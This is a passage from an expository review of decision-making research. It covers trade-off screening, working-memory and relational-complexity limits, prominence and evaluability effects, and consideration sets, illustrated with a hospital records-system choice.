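Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice*, propose a rule between weighing and elimination. A person moves from one option to another only if

largest gain > M × largest loss

where M sets how much a gain has to exceed a loss. Moving from D to C gains 40 points of safety and loses 35 on both cost and reversibility. With M at 1 the person accepts the move, but with M at 1.5 they would need a gain of more than 52.5 and refuse it. They would also refuse to move from C to D, so the rule leaves the choice open. With M at 0.8 it favours each plan over the other, and the person needs something else to decide.

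Only two differences count in each comparison, however many attributes the options have. Dubey and colleagues have tested the rule only in simulations. When artificial choosers followed it, the researchers could recover M from their choices almost perfectly (a correlation of .999). M can therefore be measured if people use the rule, but the simulations don't show whether they do.

Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, model people who notice each attribute only some of the time. Under their multiplicative rule, the probability of choosing an option that is best on every attribute is the product of the probabilities of noticing each attribute. If each probability is .9, that option is chosen 66 percent of the time with four attributes and 43 percent with eight. Otherwise the person nearly always chooses nothing.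 Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that under this rule, adding attributes never makes any option more likely to be chosen.

They also prove that the rule is equivalent to seven conditions on choice probabilities. Under one of them, if people choose an option 80 percent of the time when they see only its cost and 75 percent when they see only its safety, they choose it 60 percent of the time when they see both. Experiments can test whether people meet that condition. Existing evidence counts against the rule as a full account, because the rule can't produce the attraction effect unless the relevant attributes change. An additive version can produce that effect but not the compromise effect, and Noguchi and Stewart's participants showed both.

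### What would bring a lost attribute back?

Under either view, an attribute can stop influencing people's choices, but the remedy differs. If people skip attributes because weighing them takes too much effort, a clearer display or a later deadline should lead them to consider those attributes again. If they learned from experience to skip them, any change will be slow and will depend on whether they find out that skipping led to worse choices.

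If people automatically integrate whatever they can see, the display matters much more than the deadline. Forst and Glöckner's slower group chose slightly better but showed no clear sign of using a different process. If people stop at a threshold, they may ignore later attributes, however clear the display is, until something gives them a reason to want more evidence. If they count small comparisons, they can make more of them in more time, but will still treat a large advantage like a modest one.

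The experiments on single-process models used only two or three options, so they can't show which remedy would work for a person facing eight.

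## How many dimensions can a person combine at once?

Psychologists have produced three kinds of figures for how much the mind can handle, but none sets a ceiling on the number of attributes a person can weigh. People often use these figures to explain shortcuts, reasoning that someone who can keep only seven things in mind, or four, can't handle a table with eight attributes. Some of the figures count the items people can remember for a moment. Others count the variables people can relate to one another in a single step of thought, or the cues (pieces of information) that predict a person's judgments over many cases.

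### Holding items in mind

George Miller made the number seven famous in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). He distinguished bits, which measure information, from chunks, which are units that mean something to the person. Listeners identifying tones from larger and larger sets managed about 2.5 bits per judgment, enough to tell roughly six tones apart. That figure measures how finely people can judge one dimension. Memory for a list depends more on the number of chunks than the number of bits, so people can remember more by grouping items into larger chunks. Someone who reads the digits 1, 9, 6 and 9 as a year has one chunk to remember instead of four.

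Nelson Cowan puts the limit lower. In *The Magical Mystery Four* he describes a central memory store that holds 3 to 5 meaningful items in young adults. The number depends partly on what one counts, as an exchange recounted in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* shows. Pascual-Leone objected that Cowan had counted only factual knowledge and left out the attention needed to keep a procedure active. Counting both would probably bring the figure closer to seven. Cowan answered that people in Pascual-Leone's own tasks saw the material long enough to rehearse or group it. Pascual-Leone's objection matters for choice because a person who weighs plans in their head has to remember the rule as well as the scores.

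People may also remember the items but forget which ones go together. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember word lists of different lengths and tested them on a word picked at random. People made more errors on longer lists, but when they were wrong, they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. Someone trying to remember the table of four plans could likewise recall a score of 45 but not whether it was C's cost or D's safety.

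### Relating variables in one step

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argue that reasoning depends less on the number of items than on how many variables a person must relate at the same time. They call this number relational complexity and illustrate it with the choice of a restaurant:

- **Two variables.** The amount of money you have determines where you eat. Each amount goes with a restaurant.
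- **Three variables.** You spend more on an important occasion, but importance makes more difference when you have plenty of money than when you have little. Each combination of money and importance now goes with a restaurant.
- **Four variables.** Hunger also makes you spend more, though not when you are really poor. You need to know your money, the importance of the occasion and your hunger together before you can choose.

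A task is as complex as its hardest step, assuming the person uses the least demanding method available. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but none of them is complex. Halford and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people can process about one relation among four variables at a time, which they call a soft limit.

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested the limit with problems that are hard to break into parts. Participants looked at bar charts of invented data on everyday topics and chose the wording that matched each chart. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. One chart topic involved a two-way interaction in which people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate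 cakes. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference between carrot and chocolate cakes depends on a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing. A four-way interaction adds a fourth variable.

The researchers compared two separate three-way interactions with a single four-way one, to keep the number of bars and the amount of text about the same. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way problems than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way problem. Halford, Baker and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation for the result, given the participants' backgrounds.

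The count of four includes the result, so the limit is about three influences acting jointly on it. In the restaurant example, the fourth variable is the choice of restaurant, which the other three influence. In the cake problems, the wording turns fresh and frozen into a single preference, which three other variables modify.

In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave 86 Chinese college students a version of the cake task. After practising with feedback, each student solved two problems of each type, choosing from four answers per problem while the chart stayed on the screen. The percentages below come from adding up the researchers' counts.

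| Problem | Answers correct | Students with both right | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate two-way interactions | 92% | 75 of 86 | 24.5 |
| One three-way interaction | 84% | 65 of 86 | 36.0 |
| Two separate three-way interactions | 84% | 63 of 86 | 51.6 |
| One four-way interaction | 72% | 50 of 86 | 64.9 |

Students were as accurate with two three-way interactions as with one, though they took longer. They made more mistakes when the same amount of information formed a single four-way interaction. The larger problems always came second, so practice may have helped a little with them. The last row shows that more than half of the students solved both four-way problems, which is why "soft limit" is the better term.

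### Why four variables doesn't mean four attributes

A person can calculate a weighted sum one attribute at a time. Each addition relates only three numbers, such as plan C's running total of 47.5, the 17 points for its speed and the new total of 64.5. Twenty attributes would require more additions and give the person more chances to make a mistake, but no single step would be more complex.

Halford and colleagues make the same point in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, a reply to their critics. Two critics had suggested that, on this theory, putting eight items in order would mean relating all eight at once. Halford and colleagues explain that a person can insert the items one by one and never relate more than three at a time. The load depends on how much the person processes in one step, not on how much information the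 whole task contains. The 2005 experiment is therefore not evidence that people can weigh only four attributes.

A person using a weighted sum can consider attributes one at a time because each attribute's contribution doesn't depend on the other scores. When the value of one attribute depends on another, the person has to consider them together.

Suppose the four plans are ways to replace a hospital's records system. If staff can go back to the old system, a slow changeover does no harm. If they can't, every extra week leaves them with records they can't trust. Speed then matters only if the plan is irreversible. With a weight of .2 for speed, and full credit for any plan that staff can undo, speed contributes these points:

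| | Speed 40 | Speed 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can't go back | 8 | 18 |
| Staff can go back | 20 | 20 |

Raising speed from 40 to 90 adds ten points in the first row and nothing in the second. A weighted sum would add the same amount in both rows, so no single weight for speed fits both. If a reversibility score of 50 or more means staff can go back, B, C and D all get the full 20 points, and C's lead over D shrinks from 4 points to 2.

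This case involves three variables: speed, reversibility and the value of speed. Safety becomes a fourth if the safest plans keep paper records during the changeover, so that even an irreversible change can be slow without much harm. If a cheap plan also leaves money for temporary staff who can limit the harm, cost becomes a fifth, one more than the researchers took to be the limit.

The number of combinations also grows quickly as attributes are added. If four attributes are each either good or bad, a weighted sum needs four weights. But if the value of each attribute can depend on all the others, the person may need a separate value for each of the 16 combinations. With eight attributes, there are 8 weights and 256 combinations.

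### Chunks, notes and tables

According to Halford and colleagues, people get around the limit by splitting a problem into steps (segmentation) or merging several variables into one (conceptual chunking). In the hospital example, someone can segment the problem by checking reversibility first and then looking at speed only for the irreversible plans. Or they can merge reversibility and speed into a new attribute, "weeks without reliable records", which is zero for a plan that staff can undo and equals the length of the changeover for any other plan. A weighted sum works again once this attribute replaces the other two.

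Chunking hides the relations inside the chunk. A plan with zero weeks may be very fast or just easy to undo. If the hospital later decides to scrap the old system early, the person has to take the chunk apart to find out which plans are still acceptable.

Both methods also require the person to see how the variables are connected. The reply to critics illustrates this with a puzzle used by the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? If x is tomorrow and the days are numbered from Sunday as 1 to Friday as 6, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. Simple arithmetic gives 4, which is Wednesday. Most of the difficulty lies in turning the sentence into the equation, because the person has to grasp the whole structure before they can safely work on any step separately.

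Notes and tables mainly help with memory. A person with the table of plans in front of them doesn't need to remember whether 45 belonged to C's cost or D's safety. They can write down a running total and return to it after an interruption. But they still have to notice that speed depends on reversibility.

*Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph* (Boger and Franconeri, 2024) shows how easily people overlook a relation in plain view. Adults recruited online studied a small bar graph for 15 seconds, knowing they would have to describe interesting patterns. Each graph contained something improbable. In one with only four bars, a phone's battery lasted longer on video calls than on audio calls. When the two relevant bars stood apart, 58 percent of people missed this, compared with 32 percent when the bars stood close together. In another graph, a child became shorter between the ages of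 10 and 12. This was missed by 44 percent of people when the bars stood apart and by no one when they stood close together. About 20 people saw each version.

These people could presumably have compared the right bars if told which ones, so the experiment measures what people notice unprompted. Even four values allow six pairwise comparisons, and viewers make only some of them. For the hospital plans, it would help to put speed next to reversibility and note that speed counts only for the irreversible plans, but whoever prepares the table has to know about this dependence first.

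### Does less capacity mean more shortcuts?

Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, propose that memory and reasoning have related limits. If so, people with less capacity might simplify sooner as a table grows. When the University of Queensland (2005) announced the results of the cake experiment, Halford similarly warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves some aspects out. The experiment showed that people make mistakes and lose confidence when too many variables interact, but it didn't test whether they then change how they choose.

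Peron came closer to testing this by comparing older adults, young adults and experts, who represented reduced, normal and enhanced mental resources. As predicted, older adults simplified the most and experts the least. But age and expertise are only rough measures of mental capacity. An expert may search more thoroughly because they already know which attributes matter and what a typical score looks like. Peron acknowledged that ageing and expertise might change how people think as well as how much mental effort they can make, and found that the topic of the decision also affected how people searched. Because the thesis used only four-by-four and eight-by-eight tables, its results show which groups simplify more but not the table size at which each group starts to simplify.

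Coupey's experiment with scratch paper is in some ways better evidence, because it directly changed how much people had to remember. People worked option by option far more often when they could take notes, which suggests that they use some shortcuts because remembering scores is hard. Among the seven people whom Bettman and colleagues timed, those who were slow at arithmetic searched less evenly, which points to a cause other than memory. To separate these causes, researchers could measure each person's memory and arithmetic skill, then have everyone choose from tables of several sizes while half of them also remember a list of digits.

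### How few cues predict a judgment?

When researchers use policy capturing, an equation with one or two cues may predict an expert's judgments nearly as well as an equation with ten, even if the expert uses more than two. This can happen when the cues rise and fall together, because one cue then carries much of the same information as the others.

Suppose a loan officer rates companies on four cues and gives them equal weight, and every pair of cues has a correlation of r. With n such cues, any single one accounts for this share of the variation in the ratings:

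(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

If an officer uses four cues equally, one cue explains 25 percent of the variance in the ratings when the cues are unrelated and 85 percent when they correlate at .8. With eight cues correlated at .8, one cue explains 82.5 percent. A researcher could drop the other seven from the equation with little loss of fit, and so miss cues that the officer uses. The researcher could also credit the officer with using a cue they never read, because that cue may predict the ratings well if it correlates with one they do read.

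Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing cases in which the cues vary independently. Some of these cases, such as a company with high profits and no cash, may look odd to experts who have never seen one like them, and the experts may judge them differently from real cases. Process tracing works with real cases, but it can't show how much weight an expert gives each cue.

Even when the cues are unrelated, an equation that predicts decisions well may leave out an important cue. Suppose the loan officer rejects any company whose director has a conviction for fraud, and one applicant in two hundred has such a director. An equation fitted to the officer's past decisions would predict them almost as well without that cue.

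## Which attributes are kept and which are dropped?

People who simplify a choice don't always keep the attributes that matter most to them. They are more likely to keep an attribute if it is important to them, and when choosing, they can give it more weight than their own trade-offs would justify. But they also favour attributes they find easy to judge or that the display makes easy to compare.

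### Choosing between options of equal value

Most theories of choice predict that someone who has adjusted two options until they are equally good will pick each about half the time. Slovic tested this prediction in four experiments in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (1974; published as a journal article in 1975). In one experiment, 101 students filled in a missing value in each of ten pairs of options to make the two equally attractive, and later chose between them. For example, one gift package contained $10 in cash and a coupon book worth $32, and the other contained $20 in cash and a coupon book whose value the student had to supply.

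Across the ten pairs, students chose the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important 78 percent of the time. The share ranged from 64 percent for athletes compared on chin-ups and sit-ups to 88 percent for the gift packages, and it tended to be higher when the two attributes differed more in importance. When the students chose again a week later, 80 percent gave the same answer, so they were not choosing at random.

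The students might have undervalued the more important attribute when they filled in the missing number, which would have made the options unequal from the start. Slovic therefore ran a version without numbers. He asked 11 people who were typists or relied on them to imagine a faster typist and a neater one whose advantages exactly offset each other. Ten chose the neater typist. He then interviewed six more people and corrected them whenever they denied that the typists were equal. Five chose the neater one, and the sixth refused to choose and suggested tossing a coin. In the interview he printed, a woman kept inventing advantages for the neater typist, such as higher intelligence, so some people may never have accepted the tie.

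Slovic thought people chose this way because the choice was easy to justify to themselves and others. Payne also lists ease of justification as a possible benefit of a decision strategy, along with speed and a low risk of error. But people might use an attribute's importance only to break ties, and Slovic acknowledged that his data couldn't show whether it also distorts choices between options they don't value equally.

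Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988, reprinted 2012), found that the weight people give an attribute depends on how they are asked to compare the options. In one problem, about 600 people die on Israel's roads each year. Programme X would cut the deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. Of the people who chose between the programmes, 67 percent picked X. In a matching task, other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make them equally good. Someone who answered that X should cost $40 million implied that it was too expensive at $55 million, and so was counted as favouring Y. By this measure, only 4 percent of this group favoured X.

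Programme X saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most people accepted that price when choosing between the programmes, but rejected it when matching them, which meant filling in a missing figure to make the two equally attractive. The more important attribute tends to count for more in choosing than in matching, which is called the prominence effect. One explanation is that matching forces people to work out an exchange rate between lives and money, while choosing only requires them to decide which matters more.

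Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, replicated the result and found that it extended beyond these two tasks. People favoured the more important attribute when they chose or said how strongly they preferred an option, and did so less when they matched options or put a money value on them. Ratings fell in between. A reviewer may therefore give safety more weight when asked which plan to approve than when asked how much extra a safer plan is worth. The experiments can't show which answer better reflects what the person values.

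In 1974 Slovic also predicted that a government torn between an alliance that is better for trade and one that is better for defence would choose defence with a probability of .7 or .8. He later argued that national security crowds out humanitarian aims in the same way. Governments say they value the lives of foreign civilians, but leave them unprotected when intervening would weaken security somewhat, because choices made for security are easier to justify.

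This argument extrapolates a long way from studies of gifts and typists. A government that stays out of a war may really value security more, or may doubt that intervening would work. A direct test would have the same officials match some options and choose between others. Prominence also doesn't always work against humanitarian aims. In the road safety problem, it gave more weight to saving lives.

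*Preference Construction under Prominence* (Evangelidis) describes people relying less on the most important attribute when its values seem unreliable. In four experiments, Hair and Bond (2017) found the familiar tendency to study bad news about an option more closely than good news only for the attributes people considered most important. For other attributes, the tendency was weaker or reversed, so a weakness on a minor attribute may attract little attention.

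### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

People can care a lot about an attribute without knowing whether a particular score on it is good. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students in Chicago what salary they would pay a programmer who had to use a computer language called KY. Some students saw two candidates side by side (joint evaluation), and others saw only one of them (separate evaluation). The average salaries below come from a later review, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999).

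| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average, out of 5 | Salary when seen together | Salary when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant at their own university, but few could say whether ten programs was a lot. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they rated their understanding at 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. Students who saw one candidate therefore relied mainly on grades. Those who saw both could tell that 70 programs was far more than ten, and they gave experience more weight. The $2,000 gap in joint evaluation was not statistically significant, but the reversal between the two conditions was.

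Hsee then changed how easy an attribute was to judge while keeping the options the same. He asked 202 students to make offers for one or both of two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of .003 percent, and the other held 20 discs and had .01 percent. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Among those told nothing more about distortion, students who saw only one player offered more if it was the 20-disc one, while students who saw both tended to offer more for the one with better sound. The other students also read that distortion in most players ranged from .002 percent (best) to .012 percent (worst), and they offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw one or both.

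The prominence effect can't easily explain this result, because the extra sentence made distortion easier to judge without making sound quality more important. An experiment with televisions shows that clarifying one attribute can reduce the influence of another. One set scored 90 for picture clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other scored 40 and 18. When the scores had no units, students valued the clearer set more whether they saw both sets or only one, although the difference was not significant when they saw only one. When students knew that the warranty score was a number of months, those who saw only one set tended to value the set with the longer warranty more. The picture scores were the same as before, but the warranty was now easier to judge.

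Separate evaluation can even favour an option that is plainly no better. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) gives an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein which suggests that the same effect may occur in politics. When people compare two candidates, they tend to prefer one who would create 5,000 jobs but has a minor conviction to one who would create 1,000 and has a clean record. When they judge each candidate alone, they tend to favour the one with the clean record.

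According to Hsee and colleagues, how well people can judge a score depends on what they know about its distribution. In their example, two business school applicants score 610 and 590 on an admission test. Someone who sees the scores separately and knows only that higher is better will judge them about equally. Someone who believes the average is 500 will consider both good, but someone who believes it is 600 will consider 610 good and 590 bad. A reference point like this works much like a cutoff.

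If people also know the best and worst possible scores, they can judge how large a difference is. The 20 points between the applicants cover a fifth of a range from 550 to 650 but only a twentieth of a range from 400 to 800. Hsee and colleagues expect the difference to have more influence in the narrower range. Whoever chooses the range to report can therefore make the same difference look large or small.

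### Does seeing more options help?

A reviewer who sees several plans in one table is evaluating them jointly, so a hard-to-judge attribute should gain weight. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* supports the idea that seeing options together affects preferences in itself. In that study, people preferred gambles with widely varying payoffs when they evaluated each gamble separately and less variable ones when they evaluated them jointly, whether they chose a gamble or set a selling price for it.

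It is unclear whether the gain persists in a large table. Most of the research uses one or two options. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the reversal. None of these experiments tested eight options.

Adding options may or may not help people judge an attribute. A table of eight plans shows more of an attribute's range than a table of two, which should make each score easier to judge. But the person has to read down the column to benefit, and in Noguchi and Stewart's model people make only a few of the many comparisons that a large table allows. Someone who eliminates options may also never reach that column. And if all eight plans are dangerous, the least dangerous will look good by comparison, so people may misjudge an attribute even after reading every score.

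### Using information in the form shown

In 1972 Slovic proposed the concreteness principle, which is that people tend to use only the information a display makes explicit, and to use it in the form shown. This implies that people will often neglect an attribute if they have to calculate, convert or remember something before comparing options on it.

Russo applied this reasoning to supermarkets in *The Value of Unit Price Information* (1977). A unit price, such as the price per ounce, lets shoppers compare packages of different sizes. Stores usually printed it on a separate shelf tag for each product, so shoppers had to walk along the shelf and remember the numbers. When a store instead posted the same prices in one list that ranked the brands by unit price, they were easier to compare, and shoppers used them more and saved more money.

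People also tend to give less weight to an attribute when information about it is missing for some options. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked people which of two students would earn better grades in college. Both students had a score on one attribute, such as English skills, and each had a score on another attribute that was missing for the other student. People gave more weight to the shared attribute, even after the researchers warned them not to. If only one of several plans comes with an estimate of long-term risk, reviewers may give that estimate too little weight, even when they know about this tendency.

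*Turning-on Dimensional Prominence in Decision Making* proposes a model in which adding a missing attribute to an option can make people less likely to choose it. Its example is a choice between a savings plan and a checking account that pays no interest. If the bank adds some interest to the checking account, the account improves, but interest becomes more prominent because it is now an explicit feature of both options. Customers then become more likely to choose the savings plan, which pays more interest.

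The choice of unit also affects how people judge an option. Bartels (2006) describes a public programme whose opponent quotes its total cost and the percentage of harm it prevents, while its supporter quotes the cost per person and the number of people it helps. Many studies have found that people respond to the proportion saved as well as the number, so a programme that prevents 9 of 10 deaths can look better than one that prevents 50 of 1,000, although it saves fewer lives.

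### How the weightiest attribute can be lost

Suppose the hospital that is replacing its records system has four new plans. Its managers give the long-term risk of losing records a weight of .5, cost a weight of .3 and the length of the changeover a weight of .2. The supplier reports long-term risk as an index on which lower is better, and nobody at the hospital has seen the index before.

| Plan | Cost | Changeover | Long-term risk index | Weighted total |
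|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $2.2 million | 6 months | 0.41 | 48 |
| Q | $2.6 million | 5 months | 0.33 | 54 |
| R | $3.2 million | 8 months | 0.09 | 69 |
| S | $2.8 million | 11 months | 0.29 | 44 |

The totals use a score from 0 to 100 for each attribute, based on ranges of $2 million to $4 million, 4 to 14 months, and 0.05 to 0.45 on the index. R wins easily because its risk is close to the lowest possible.

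A manager who eliminates plans might start with the attributes that are easiest to judge:

1. A ceiling of $3 million on cost removes R.
2. A limit of 9 months on the changeover removes S.
3. P and Q remain, with risk scores of 0.41 and 0.33. The manager doesn't know whether either is acceptable and takes the cheaper plan, P.

The hospital ends up with the plan that has the highest long-term risk of the four. If the manager had started with risk and set a limit of 0.25, only R would have remained.

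The managers need an explanation of the index before the first elimination, for instance a line above the table giving the best and worst scores, as in Hsee's experiment with CD players. A manager who learned only at the third step that P is close to the worst possible score would probably take Q instead, but would already have eliminated R. By Russo's reasoning, listing the plans in order of risk should also help. A more familiar unit, such as the chance of losing records within ten years, would show the managers what a difference of 0.1 means, which a range alone can't do.

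The choice depends on the cutoff as well as the order. With a ceiling of $3.3 million, R would have passed the first two steps and then been chosen under a risk limit of 0.25. But if the hospital really can't spend more than $3 million, removing R is correct however safe it is.

No experiment described here shows that people eliminate attributes in order of ease. Hsee measured what people would pay, and most of his participants had one or two options and two attributes that differed. The prominence effect suggests instead that the managers would start with risk because they consider it most important. It is an open question whether ease or importance determines the order when the most important attribute is also the hardest to judge.

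### Hard to judge, or not worth judging?

People may also drop an attribute because they don't care about it. This isn't a mistake, and a clearer display would only draw attention to something irrelevant. Hsee and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case because they assume people care about the attributes in question. The case may be common, since several earlier studies found that the attributes people ignored were the ones that mattered less to them.

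A record of what people looked at doesn't show whether they skipped an attribute because they didn't care about it or because they found it hard to judge. Asking people to rate each attribute's importance helps, but they may rate an attribute highly because it sounds important. A better test is to make the attribute easier to judge and see whether the choice changes. In the CD player experiment, students who saw one player valued better sound more once they knew the range, so they must have cared about sound all along. If the hospital's managers saw the range of the risk index before eliminating anything and still removed R, difficulty in judging the index would be a much less likely explanation.

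## What happens when people screen options before comparing them?

When the hospital's managers removed plan R for costing more than $3 million, they were screening, which means removing options based on a few attributes before comparing the rest. The remaining options form the consideration set. Researchers call the whole process, a quick screen followed by a closer comparison, two-stage choice. *Broadening the Definition of Decision Making* argues that decision research has dealt almost entirely with the second stage and largely overlooked how options reach it.

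### When is one more option worth considering?

Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, argue that even a person who wants the best result has good reason to leave some options out. Each option they consider takes time and thought, and it helps only if it turns out to be the best in the set. The more options the set already contains, the less likely that is. One more option is worth considering as long as

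expected value of the best of n + 1 options − expected value of the best of n options > cost of considering one more

Suppose all the options look equally promising at first, and their true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Standard statistical tables then give the gain from each addition:

| Options considered | Expected value of the best, in points above average | Gain from the last one added |
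|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 12.7 | 1.0 |

If considering an option takes effort equivalent to 1.5 points, the person should stop at four, however many more are available. If a longer list of attributes doubled that effort to 3 points, they should stop at two. Hauser and Wernerfelt cite a 1978 study by Belonax and Mittelstaedt in which people with more criteria to apply formed smaller consideration sets. People may therefore respond to extra attributes by ignoring some options as well as some attributes. But extra attributes can also reveal larger differences between options, which would make it worth considering more options.

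Hauser and Wernerfelt designed the model for things people buy repeatedly. In George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, a shopper examines several brands, finds the best one and has no reason to consider the others again. In Hauser and Wernerfelt's model, a brand's value varies from one occasion to the next, which explains why shoppers keep several brands in mind. Someone who often serves Greek food may keep a resin-flavoured Greek wine in the cellar, even though they would drink something else on most evenings. Shoppers can also spread the effort of investigating a new brand over many later purchases. A hospital that chooses a records system once can't do that, so it has more reason to keep its list short.

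The model requires only that shoppers behave, on average, as if they did these calculations. Hauser and Wernerfelt compared it with data on how many brands people consider. Of 299 people in a study of deodorants, 31.8 percent considered three brands and 23.1 percent considered four, while the model gave 34.1 and 19.6 percent. However, they had chosen the model's settings to fit these same figures, and the model failed a standard test of fit in some larger samples. They also accept that other theories might explain the data as well.

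A later theory, in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets*, also assumes that attention takes effort. It implies that even people who use their attention as well as possible will generally have some options they never choose.

### How many options do people consider?

In the published studies that Hauser and Wernerfelt collected, typical consideration sets ranged from 2.0 options, for cars in Norway, to 8.1, for cars in the United States. In a second group of figures, from a system for forecasting sales of new products called Assessor, they ranged from 2.2 air fresheners to 6.9 beers. Between 6 and 47 brands were available.

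These figures depend on what the researchers counted. The Canadian figure of 7.0 beers is the number of brands people considered, while the figures of 2.6 and 3.0 come from studies that counted the brands people bought over one or two years, which leaves out brands they considered and rejected. The American car figure is also doubtful, because Hauser and Wernerfelt's own text puts the number at two to five cars, partly based on the same study.

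Hauser estimated in 1978 that knowing which brands were in a person's consideration set accounted for 78 percent of the uncertainty about their final choice that his model could explain. Knowing their preferences among those brands accounted for the other 22 percent.

An option may also become less likely to enter the set as its competitors multiply. Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2024) assume in their model that an option's chance of being considered never rises when more options are added. For example, a shopper who notices a product in a large supermarket should also notice it in a small shop. The assumption doesn't specify how quickly the chance falls.

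### Inferring the screen from choices

Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, built screening into a statistical model of choice. People weigh the options that pass the screen, and an option that fails has no chance of being chosen. The three rules in the title would treat the four plans differently:

- **Conjunctive.** With cutoffs of 50 on safety and cost, only B meets both.
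- **Disjunctive.** A plan must meet at least one cutoff. With the same two cutoffs, all four plans pass.
- **Compensatory.** A plan's weighted total must be high enough. If the person requires 60, C and D pass.

Jedidi and Kohli generalise the first two rules so that an option may have to meet only some of the criteria.

Researchers who see only the final choice can't be sure which options the person considered, so they have to allow for every possibility. Long and Morrow (2015), in *Should Optimal Designers Worry About Consideration?*, write the probability of choosing option x as

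P(x) = Σ P(S) × P(x from S)

where the sum runs over all possible consideration sets S. Suppose a person requires a cost score of 50 in 60 percent of their choices and a score of 40 in the rest. Their consideration set is B and D in the first case, and B, C and D in the second. They can't choose C more than 40 percent of the time, however safe or fast it is. With eight options there are 255 possible sets, so estimating a separate probability for each soon becomes impractical. Gilbride and Allenby avoided this problem by estimating the cutoffs instead.

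Long and Morrow also compiled results from studies that compared models with and without a screen. Five of these studies reported how often each model predicted choices correctly, and adding a screen improved that rate by 1.1, 4.5, 7.1, 8.7 and 44.1 percent. The largest gain came from a study of cars, where people seem to have firm requirements. Of its 874 respondents, 42 percent would accept a standard sedan, the most widely accepted of nine body styles, and only 10 percent would accept a minivan. The respondents' most probable rules took 219 different forms, so one average cutoff would describe very few of them.

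People also seem to weigh the options that pass screening instead of eliminating options until one is left. *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* reports that in a commercial study, a model with screening followed by compensatory choice did better than elimination by aspects. The combined rule that Payne and colleagues simulated follows the same order.

A model that leaves out screening can still predict choices well, as Johnson and Meyer found with apartments. Long and Morrow simulated car buyers who screened on body style. Models that ignored this screening sometimes predicted purchases fairly well but would have led a car maker to less profitable designs. Screening can therefore affect which options are worth offering even when adding it to a model improves predictions only slightly.

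### What a single cutoff can cost

A person who requires a cost score of at least 50 eliminates A and C from the four plans, then weighs B and D on every attribute and chooses D. C has the highest total of the four, but the person eliminated it before comparing its scores of 85 on safety and 85 on speed with the other plans. Weighing B and D more carefully won't reveal the mistake, because C is no longer part of the comparison.

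To be sure of keeping the best plan, the person would need a much lower cutoff. Suppose they have already weighed D in full. A plan that scores zero on cost but 100 on everything else has a total of 70, which beats D, so any cutoff on cost could eliminate the best plan. Safety has a weight of .4, so a plan with a safety score of x can reach at most 0.4x + 60. It is certain to lose to D only if x is below 16.25.

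Screening on a single cutoff is more likely to eliminate a good plan when importance is spread over more attributes. With eight equally weighted attributes, a plan that scores zero on one can still score 87.5 out of 100 overall. Few real plans score perfectly on everything else, so the risk is usually smaller than in this example.

Car makers have met the same problem. According to Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009), *Consumer Reports* ranked Buick as the top American car in 2008, yet few American consumers would consider one. Almost two thirds of consumers in California rejected cars from General Motors, Buick's parent company, without evaluating them, and nationally the share was closer to half. Some of these buyers may have had good reasons, such as years of trouble with earlier models, but later improvements in safety or comfort can't win over buyers who reject a car by its maker's name alone.

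### From a matter of degree to a pass

Screening can also distort how people compare the remaining options. Van Zee, Paluchowski and Beach (1992) ran seven experiments on how people use early information when they later evaluate options to choose the best one, reported in *The effects of screening and task partitioning upon evaluations of decision options*.

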